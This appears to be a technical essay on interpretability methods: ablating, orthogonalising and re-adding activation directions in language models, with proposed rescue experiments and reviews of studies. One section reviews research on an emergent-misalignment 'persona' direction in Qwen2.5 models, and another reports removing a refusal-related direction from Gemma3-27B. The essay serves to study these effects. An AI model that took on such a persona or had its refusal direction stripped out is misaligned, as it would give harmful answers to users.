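*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports a result similar to the French example. Steering away from Chinese reduced the share of Chinese characters in a model's output to 0.001, whereas a random vector of the same length left it at 0.866. Ablating the direction in a small Qwen model was much less effective. The share was 0.890 without ablation and stayed close to that when the direction was ablated at any one early or middle layer. Ablation had a large effect only at the last layer, where it reduced the share to 0.176. The paper describes this as a fallback to English and does not call the direction strictly necessary.

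Ablating a direction at one layer is a weak test of removal because later components can write the direction again, unless the ablation comes after the last layer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example in a model that runs the same layers several times. Ablating a concept's direction only in the second loop changed none of the answers, because later loops derived it again. Both studies edited activations rather than weights. In the Chinese case, a full weight edit would settle the matter by removing the direction from every component that writes it. In a looped model, the edit would apply to every loop because the loops share weights.

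Removing a direction completely can also fail to change a model's behaviour. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) computed a direction in each of 25 models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other controls. When they added it to the activations on neutral prompts, the generated text moved from vague discomfort to expressions of worthlessness as the strength increased. They then used weight orthogonalisation to remove the direction from every writing matrix, confirmed that the residual stream's component along it was zero at every layer, and gave the models 100 scenarios involving insults, rejection and failure. In 24 of the 25 models, the replies were essentially the same as before.

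Gemma 2 2B was the exception, and began to treat some of the hostility as a joke. It did so in 26 of 100 replies after two versions of the pain direction were removed, and in none after a fear direction or a random direction was removed.

These results don't show that the other models have a second route to expressing distress. Before the edit, those models mostly agreed with the user or replied that AI has no human feelings, so the edit had almost no distress to remove, as Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger test would be to ask the models to write the words of a character in pain and check whether the edited versions still could.

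### A direction that passes both tests

*From Behavior to Mechanism* tested removal and addition on a behaviour that did occur. Llama-3.3-70B received 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. It answered 58 and asked a clarifying question in response to the other 42. The study used half of the requests to compute a direction, the difference in mean activations between the two groups at layer 40, and tested it on the other half. To steer the model, it scaled the direction to unit length and added a multiple of it at layer 40 for every token.

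| Amount added | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The median length of the residual stream at that layer was 12.1, so the largest steering vectors were as long as a typical activation. Steering at −3 and +3 is closer to the changes that might occur in the model without intervention, and it had smaller effects.

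For removal, the study ablated the same direction at all 80 layers. It did this twice, exchanging the halves used for fitting and testing.

| Requests tested | No ablation | Direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Together these results are good evidence that the direction contributes to the behaviour, though 14 of the 44 clarifying questions remained. Some may have remained because the direction was estimated imperfectly. The directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82. If their errors are independent, each has a cosine of √0.82 = 0.91 with the true direction, and ablating either one leaves 18% of the true direction's squared length.

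In the same comparison, a direction fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, separated the two groups of requests about as well as the difference in means, so classification accuracy alone would have given no reason to prefer the difference in means. But the ridge directions fitted to the two halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.29. By the calculation above, ablating either one would leave 71% of the true direction's squared length.

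The study edited only activations. Ablating one direction at every layer is nearly equivalent to a full weight edit, so editing the weights would probably have given similar results for removing the direction.

### The rescue experiment

A direction could pass the removal test and the addition test for unrelated reasons. Suppose r contains part of the ordinary mean activation as well as part of the French feature. Removing r might stop the French by damaging the model's ability to write fluent text in any language, while adding r still pushes the model towards French. A rescue experiment tests both on the same model by removing the direction and then adding it back. The name comes from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and reintroduce it to see whether the lost trait returns.

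No published rescue experiment appears to use weight orthogonalisation, so the following design is a proposal.

1. Run the original model on French and English texts. Record how often it continues in French, and the average of rᵀx at each layer.
2. Remove r from every writing matrix, check that rᵀx is now zero throughout, and measure how much of the French has gone.
3. Choose a layer, add βr to the stream there at every token, and run the French texts again. Try values of β from zero to somewhat above the original French average.
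4. Repeat this with other vectors of the same length, including random ones and, if possible, a vector perpendicular to r that also steers the original model towards French.
5. Add βr on the English texts as well.

The result of each run can be expressed as a recovery fraction:

recovery = (rescued − edited) / (original − edited)

If the original model continues 90% of texts in French, the edited model 10% and the rescued model 70%, the recovery is 60/80 = 0.75. The fraction means little if the edit barely changed the behaviour, because then the denominator is close to zero.

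### Why the dose stays constant

Let y be the edited model's stream just before the addition, so rᵀy = 0, and let P = I − r rᵀ as before. After the addition, the stream is y + βr. The next component reads this, computes some h, and writes PWh. The stream's component along r is then

rᵀ(y + βr + PWh) = 0 + β + 0 = β

The added vector may change h considerably, but the outputs of this component and every later one are still perpendicular to r. The residual stream's coefficient along r therefore stays at β through the last layer.

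Directional ablation after every write would remove the added βr at the next write, because P(y + βr + Wh) = y + PWh. A researcher can avoid this by setting the component along r to β each time instead of to zero, which gives y + βr + PWh, the same as in the edited model. Either method can therefore add the direction back, but the weight edit needs only one intervention while the model runs, instead of one after every write.

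In the original model, the dose doesn't stay constant. The stream already has some component a along r, and later components write more in response to the added vector. If they write g for each unit added, the total is

a + (1 + g)β

So a dose that works in the original model will usually be wrong for the edited one. Suppose the component along r is 4 on English text and 9 on French text. If later components amplify the direction with g = 2/3, adding 3 to the original model on English text raises the component by 5, from 4 to 9. The same dose in the edited model gives only 3, which is below even the English value. If later components oppose the direction with g = −7/12, it takes a dose of 12 to reach 9 in the original model, and that dose gives 12 in the edited model, which is above the French value.

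The dose may also suit some layers better than others. The residual stream usually gets longer with depth, and later components read it after normalisation, so the same dose has less influence on what they read. A dose of 9 is 45% of the length of a stream of length 20, but 15% of one of length 60. The original model might have written more along the French direction as the stream grew, and the researcher would then have to add more at later layers to match it.

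### What the result implies

The English and French averages, 4 and 9 in the example, are especially informative doses. If a dose of 4 restores the French, the edited model failed because zero was an abnormal value, and producing French didn't depend on the difference between French and English text along r. If 4 does nothing and 9 restores the behaviour completely, the edited model lacked a signal about as large as the one French text normally produces.

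A complete rescue doesn't prove that r is the only direction that works, because many vectors can steer a model in the same way. A vector perpendicular to r might rescue the French equally well. If so, later layers respond to several directions, and the rescue is weak evidence about r in particular. Adding a constant amount of r also can't restore the model's ability to choose the right language, since it should make the edited model write French on English texts too. Because the researcher decides which texts r is added on, the rescue is evidence that r helps produce French, but not that r helps recognise it.

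When steering restores the behaviour only partly, the reason is often that it adds the same multiple of r at every token, while the original component along r varied between tokens, or that layers before the chosen one receive none of the added vector. Varying β by token would test the first explanation, and adding r at an earlier layer would test the second.

A failed rescue means that one constant amount of r can't replace what the model was writing along r, perhaps because r carries several signals that change sign from one token to the next. It doesn't mean that the edit destroyed something beyond r, because the full edit deletes only what components write along r. If a researcher recorded each of those amounts in the original run and added each one back at the same token and the same write, the edited model would reproduce the original exactly. Before concluding that a constant amount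 is inadequate, the researcher should check that the code for adding r can steer the unedited model.

The more the added component copies from the original run, as in the exact replay, the more certain recovery becomes and the less evidence it provides. The closest published experiment, in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026), has this problem. Foo and Lee ablated a direction from the activations at one layer, then added back the component they had recorded for the same prompt. This restored most of the lost effect on the model's first output token, while doing the same with a random direction restored none.

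Subtracting a vector's component along r and then adding it back returns the original vector. The match was imperfect in Foo and Lee's experiment only because they rescaled the activation after ablation to keep its length and added the value recorded at the end of the prompt to every token. Their result therefore mainly shows that one number per prompt can replace the separate values at each token. They also found that changing the model's preference for the first token doesn't always change what it goes on to write, so rescue experiments should measure complete answers.

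*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) runs a similar test on attention heads by restoring a prompt's own activations after an ablation. As the title indicates, this can work for a head even when using activations from another prompt fails. Taking β from the average over other French texts avoids relying on the tested prompt's own activations.

### A misalignment persona in Qwen2.5-32B

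The effect of adding or removing a direction can also depend on the model and on whether it is still being trained. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They computed a "persona" direction as the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. All their edits were to activations, and only fine-tuning changed the weights.

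To test whether the direction is enough to cause misaligned answers, they took it from a model fine-tuned on insecure code and added it to the activations of another model that shared only its pretraining. Across three training runs, with 800 answers per run, this produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time (roughly 23 per run), compared with about 1.1% (roughly 9 per run) for random directions. The difference is reliable, but about 97% of the answers were still not misaligned by their measure.

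Testing whether the persona direction is necessary for misalignment required a model that was misaligned more often, so the test used one fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Ablating that model's own persona direction in a band of layers reduced misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, while ablating a random direction left them at about 22%. Ablating the direction from insecure code didn't reduce them either.

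The two results therefore concern different directions in different models. When Drake and Eberstadt added the medical direction to the base model, the effect was modest and clearly exceeded the controls only at the highest strength. There is fairly good evidence that this direction is necessary in one model, and weaker evidence that it is sufficient in another.

They also built a persona vector by a separate procedure that did not use a misaligned fine-tuned model. Adding this vector to the ordinary instruction-tuned model made 11.5% of its answers misaligned, whereas adding the insecure-code direction at the same length produced no misaligned answers in 800. But ablating the persona vector from the medical model did not reduce misalignment. A direction can therefore be sufficient to cause misalignment in one model but unnecessary for it in another, even when both models were trained from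 the same pretrained weights.

One of their experiments resembles a rescue and shows how the wrong steering strength can mislead. Full fine-tuning on insecure code, which updates every weight, had not made the model broadly misaligned, so they added the persona direction to see whether misalignment would appear. The misalignment rate stayed at or below 0.25%. However, the instruction-tuned model they used as a positive control didn't respond either at the strengths they had calibrated on the base model. After recalibration, the base model responded, but both instruction-tuned models still did not. The original failure was therefore not evidence of an effect specific to fine-tuning on insecure code.

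### Pushing against a direction during training

The most surprising results came from intervening during fine-tuning and stopping the intervention before the evaluation. The figures in this table are averages over three training runs of the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Training data and method | Intervention during training | Misaligned, no intervention | Misaligned, persona direction | Misaligned, random direction |
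|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice, all weights | Subtract direction | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| Insecure code, all weights | Add direction | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.58% |
| Insecure code, low-rank update | Ablate direction | 5.1% | 1.2% | 5.0% |

Steering away from the persona made the medical model worse. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the same treatment raised misalignment from 24.2% to 49.7%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the steering. Suppose the model fits the medical data best with a component of 5 along r, and the researcher subtracts 4 at every step. Training then has to adjust the weights to write 9, so that 5 remains after the subtraction. Once the researcher stops subtracting, the component is 9 instead of 5.

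They attribute the contrast with insecure code to the direction's role in each task. For insecure code, the persona is a shortcut, and a model that can't use it learns the coding task another way. For bad medical advice, the persona is part of a larger solution, and training preserves it. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differ in more than their data. They subtracted the direction in the medical case and ablated it in the insecure-code case, and they updated all the weights in one and a low-rank set in the other.

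Subtracting r during training could have a very different effect from ablating it, because the model can learn to cancel a fixed subtraction by writing more along r. Ablation removes whatever earlier components write along r, so writing more has much less effect. Ablating r during the medical training would show whether the data or the type of intervention caused the reversal.

The direction's causal role depends on the conditions. Removing it from the finished medical model halved the misalignment, but steering against it during training increased the misalignment. The results are compatible because the weights were fixed in the first case and could adapt in the second. A claim that a behaviour requires a direction should therefore specify the model, the inputs, the strength of the intervention and whether training continues afterwards.

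The same caution applies to weight edits, because later training can change the edited matrices or produce the behaviour in another way. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering into models' weights and then fine-tuned them. The edits persisted even in runs where the original behaviour came back. The study suggests that the behaviour no longer depended on the steering direction in those runs, but it did not test this by steering the fine-tuned models again.

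## Steering an edited model to find which components carry an effect

In a rescue experiment, a researcher removes a direction and adds the same one back. The researcher can instead inject a different direction to test whether the model's response to it depends on what the model's components write along the removed one.

In the earlier example of accented letters, a neuron in layer 3 detects accents and writes along q, and a neuron in layer 10 reads q and writes along r, the French direction. Suppose adding q to the stream at layer 5 often makes the model continue English texts in French. The researcher then removes r from the weights and adds q at layer 5 again.

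| Share of English texts continued in French | Without q | With q added | Effect of adding q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| Model with r removed | 5% | 20% | 15 points |

The edit removes 45 of the 60 points, so three quarters of the effect depends on r. The runs without q matter because the edit can also change the model's behaviour when nothing is injected.

The injected vector q should have no component along r. Weight orthogonalisation stops the model's components from writing along r, but it doesn't stop the researcher from adding r. If q has a cosine of 0.3 with r, a dose of 10 adds 3 units of r to the edited model's stream, and they stay there through the last layer. Projecting r out of q before injecting q into either model avoids this.

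### Reasons for a changed response

A smaller response after the edit can mean that r carries the effect, because q makes later components write more along r. It can also mean that r acts as a gate, so that components write the same amount along r with or without q, but later layers respond to q only when r is present. To tell these apart, the researcher can hold rᵀx at the value it had without the injection, instead of setting it to zero. This blocks any effect carried along r but leaves a gate unchanged. A larger response after the edit suggests that r was suppressing the effect.

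Damage to the model could produce any of these results. To test for this, the researcher can remove a random direction of matched size and then inject q. If the outcome is a yes-or-no answer, the edit may also have made the model more likely to say yes to any question, so the researcher should ask unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) adds that accuracy can't fall below its floor. If adding q had raised French by only 3 points in the original model, the edit would have had almost no effect to reduce.

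Finding that an edit doesn't change a response is informative only if the edit could have changed it. Tang (2026), in *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any*, asked whether models use one mechanism for two similar rules. English allows "Tom didn't buy anything" but not "Tom bought anything", and Mandarin restricts a word for "something" in a related but looser way. Ablating a direction for the English rule weakened the English effect of negation in all 11 models, by 21% to 76%, but weakened the Mandarin effect more than random directions did in only 4. By criteria fixed in advance, 7 models showed no sign of a shared mechanism. But in four models, ablating the Mandarin direction didn't weaken the Mandarin effect either, so their results can't show whether the mechanism is shared. Tang also changed the outcome measure after seeing the first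 model's results.

*Parasite Features* (2026) suggests defining two directions as non-interacting if moving an activation along one leaves the decision boundary set by the other unchanged. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tests for interaction by applying two directions in both orders and comparing the outputs. Its two directions for moral reasoning gave a difference of 0.719, compared with an average of 0.915 for 100 random pairs. The study reports this as highly significant, but it is weak evidence of independence, because 0.719 is only 1.5 standard deviations below the random average and about 8 of the random pairs would have passed the same test.

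### Injected concepts in Gemma3-27B

The most detailed study that removes one direction and injects others is about whether a model can report a change to its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. The best models noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before its own output could have revealed the concept.

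Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. For each of 500 concepts, such as bread, they recorded the model's activation on a prompt asking to hear about the concept and subtracted the average activation for ordinary words. They injected the resulting vector at layer 37, and another language model judged Gemma's answers. At the injection strength that worked best, Gemma reported an injection in about 38% of injected trials and in none of the control trials. The rates for individual concepts ranged from 0% to 100%.

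Gemma's base model, before any training as an assistant, reported injections in about 40% of injected trials but also in 42.3% of control trials, so its reports didn't distinguish the two. In OLMo-3.1-32B, which has published checkpoints, the ability to distinguish them appeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Macar and colleagues suspected that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having internal states. They removed a refusal-related direction and repeated the injections at half the usual strength, because the edited model became incoherent at higher strengths.

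| At the lower strength | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an injection, injected trials | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reports an injection, control trials | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Reports an injection and names the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |

The appendix describes an edit to the activations while the model runs, not to its weights. The logic of the design is the same, but the result doesn't show what weight orthogonalisation would have done. The comparison also changes the concept vectors along with the model, because Macar and colleagues always computed them in the same version of the model that received them. Injecting the original model's vectors into the edited one would separate the effect of the edit from that of the new vectors. Since the original model reaches 38% at its best strength, the gain of 53 points partly reflects a setting at which the original model does badly.

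### Better detection or a lower threshold

The rise in false positives raises the question of whether the edited model detects injections better or just says yes more readily. Signal detection theory offers a way to check. Suppose each trial produces an internal signal with a normal distribution, an injection raises its average by d′ standard deviations, and the model says yes when the signal passes a threshold. The edited model's two rates then give

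d′ = z(0.638) − z(0.073) = 0.353 + 1.454 = 1.81

where z converts a probability into standard deviations. A model with the same d′ but a threshold high enough to report only 10.8% of injections would have a false positive rate of 0.12%, or one in about 850 control trials. Ruling that out would take roughly 2,600 control trials without a single false positive. So the figures are compatible with an edit that only lowered the threshold.

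A lower threshold would still fit Macar and colleagues' conclusion that the model can detect more than it normally reports, but it would equally fit a general readiness to say yes. The correctly named concepts don't show which is right, because Gemma often names the concept even when the researchers write the "yes" for it. Damage is a less likely explanation, because the judge counted incoherent answers as failures to detect, which would have lowered the detection rate.

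In Gemma and four other models, removing the refusal-related direction widened the gap between detections and false positives by 14.6 to 58.2 points at each model's best setting, while removing a random direction of matched size mostly had no effect. But this comparison used only 10 control trials per setting, too few to measure a false positive rate. Two other results don't depend on removing a direction. Macar and colleagues fine-tuned the five models to prefer answers that affirm internal states, which generally raised detection and kept false positives near zero, whereas training for an emotional style raised both detection and false positives. Lindsey likewise found that some older Claude models did better in versions trained to avoid refusals.

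Lindsey tested whether injecting concepts makes a model more likely to say yes in general by asking it unrelated questions whose answer is no. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated this in two open models and found little general bias towards yes, but far more yes answers to absurd questions that resembled the one about injections. Both tests used unedited models. Asking the edited Gemma the same questions, with and without an injection, would show whether the edit itself shifts answers towards yes.

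It is easy to read too much into a higher detection rate. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that, when added at layer 29, raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 points with no false positives. But with this vector, Gemma recognised only 16.1% of answers that someone else had written for it, down from 36.3%. The researchers conclude that the vector mainly makes the model's reports about itself more assertive.

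### The layer-45 MLP and the gate features

To find where detection happens, Macar and colleagues returned to the unedited model and the higher strength. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's average output when nothing was injected. Replacing the layer-45 MLP's output reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, more than any other replacement. That MLP was also the only component whose output clearly raised detection when copied from a run with an injection into a run without one. Replacing attention layers had little effect.

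They then split the MLPs into features with transcoders and selected the 200 that most strongly favoured "No" over "Yes". Many of these "gate" features are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger in either direction. Setting them back to their no-injection values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The paper calls this ablation, although it increases the features' activity. Copying their lower values from runs with an injection into runs without one produced false reports in up to 25.1% of trials.

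The selection picked features that favour "No", so turning them up might suppress a "Yes" to any question. Intervening on the 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had almost no effect on detection, so favouring one answer is not enough for a feature to affect detection. The gates may still produce a default "no" for many kinds of question, since the top one responds to text just before an emphatic "no".

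A much more diffuse set of features suppresses the gates. Macar and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of these "evidence carriers", mostly in the layers just after the injection, and their activation grows with the injection's strength. Setting all the carriers back to their no-injection values roughly doubled the top gate's activation.

Layer 45 remained the most important MLP in the edited model, and the top gates responded to injections as they had before the edit. This pattern was weak or absent in the base model. The refusal-related direction therefore doesn't seem to create the gates. It may act after them or along a separate path to the answer, but these possibilities can't be distinguished because the edit covered the whole network.

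| Claim | Evidence | Depends on the edit? |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal-related direction holds back reports of injections | Injections into the edited model; fine-tuning to affirm internal states | Partly |
| The layer-45 MLP passes on the signal | Replacing and copying its output | No |
| Gate features maintain the default "no" | Setting features to their values in other runs | No |
| Carriers turn the gates down | Resetting carriers and measuring the gates | No |
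| The gates don't need the refusal-related direction | Gate activity and layer effects in the edited model | Yes |

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, point out that transcoders only approximate the model and that a language model judge can make mistakes. Their task uses neither transcoders nor a judge, and it avoids yes-or-no questions. They injected a concept at one of ten token positions and asked three models to name the position or answer "none". The models named the correct position in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

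Two groups of attention heads affected the models' answers. Setting 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers to their no-injection outputs made "none" a more common answer, even when one or two later "router" heads still carried the injection's location. Zou and colleagues then combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models' answers matched the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. Combining the outputs this way separates whether a model reports an injection from which position it reports, which removing either group alone could not do.

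Macar and colleagues found no attention head that mattered much. The difference may come from the task, since naming a position requires moving information from the token at that position to the answer, and only attention can do that.

### How an injected vector reaches the output

Knowing how later layers respond to an injected vector makes it easier to choose which components to edit. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced these responses in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using vectors for refusal. They ran each model on the same text with and without steering, then estimated how much each connection between two components contributed to the change in predictions. About 10% of the connections reproduced 85% of the effect. Vectors trained in different ways used largely the same connections, even though the cosine similarities between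 them were only 0.10 to 0.42.

They also steered the models while preventing the vector from changing one part of the computation.

| What the vector could not change | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, set by queries and keys | 8.83% |
| Values, including changes passed on by earlier layers | 64.00% |
| Values, direct effect of the vector only | 47.00% |
| MLP inputs, direct effect of the vector only | 45.17% |

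So the vector acted mostly by changing what heads copy and what MLPs compute, and very little by changing where heads attend. Part of the reason may be that Cheng and colleagues added the same vector s at every token. Ignoring normalisation and position encodings, the attention score between the current position i and an earlier position j becomes

(xᵢ + βs)ᵀM(xⱼ + βs) = xᵢᵀMxⱼ + βxᵢᵀMs + βsᵀMxⱼ + β²sᵀMs

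where M combines the query and key matrices. Attention weights depend only on how the scores differ between earlier positions. The terms βxᵢᵀMs and β²sᵀMs are the same for every j, so they cancel, and most of the vector's effect on the keys disappears. Only βsᵀMxⱼ, the change to the query, can redirect attention.

The injection adds βW_V s to the value at every position. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, this adds exactly βW_O W_V s to the head's output, wherever it attends. A researcher can therefore use the weights to predict that the injection will directly change the head's output along r by βrᵀW_O W_V s.

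Keys may play a larger role in other kinds of steering. When Zou and colleagues injected a vector at a single position, the term βxᵢᵀMs applied only to that position, so it no longer cancelled, and changes to the keys did matter. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that steering the queries directly redirects attention but harms the model's other abilities. Cheng and colleagues tested only one concept and one steering layer per model.

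### Editing components downstream of an injection

Partial orthogonalisation can show which components pass an effect on. The researcher injects s at one layer, removes a suspected carrier direction r from some of the components after that layer, and compares the effect of the injection with its effect in the original model:

share passed on = 1 − (effect in edited model) / (effect in original model)

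Each effect is the difference between runs of the same model with and without the injection. The edited components have to come after the injection point, because editing earlier ones changes the stream that the vector is added to, not what happens to the vector afterwards.

The removed direction can also be s itself, which stops the edited components from amplifying the injected vector. In the earlier example, a dose of 3 raised the component along a direction by 5. Editing a few model components at a time would show which of them added the other 2.

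No published study appears to have used weight edits in this way, but *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) reports a closely equivalent experiment on activations. Armstrong asked 22 models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He fixed the first answer as yes or no and measured how much this shifted the second. The yes and no versions of each conversation differed by a single token, so the whole shift had to start at that token. Ablating one direction across a band of later layers left at most 15% of the shift in any model, while ablating a random direction in the instruction-tuned models left 75% or more.

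The direction played a similar role in every model, but the heads that responded to it differed. The ten most important heads carried all of the shift in the smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28% to 40% of it in models with 70 billion parameters or more. A partial edit of ten heads could therefore succeed in a small model but mostly fail in a large one.

Editing weights in Armstrong's band of layers would be a different test from ablating activations there, because it wouldn't remove what earlier layers had already written. A weight edit also can't skip a token, as activation ablation can. In Gemma-2-27B, ablating the direction at every token raised perplexity by 1,440%, but skipping the first token, where activations are often unusually large, cut the increase to 10%.

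For the introspection circuit, a natural choice of r is the direction that the top gate feature in layer 45 reads. Evidence carriers suppress this gate by writing against that direction. A researcher could remove the direction from everything that layers 38 to 44 write, inject a concept at layer 37, and record the gate's activation and the detection rate. Any remaining suppression must then come from the injected vector itself or from layer 45's attention. Restoring the layers one at a time would show which ones carry the rest of the suppression. A single edit to an MLP output matrix covers every carrier in that layer, so the researcher would not need to identify hundreds of thousands of features first.

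The edit also removes what these layers write along r in ordinary runs, which could change the gate's baseline level and therefore the false positive rate. Adding the usual amount back as a constant would reduce this problem. Gemma normalises these layers' outputs, so an exact version would have to act on the activations instead of the weights.
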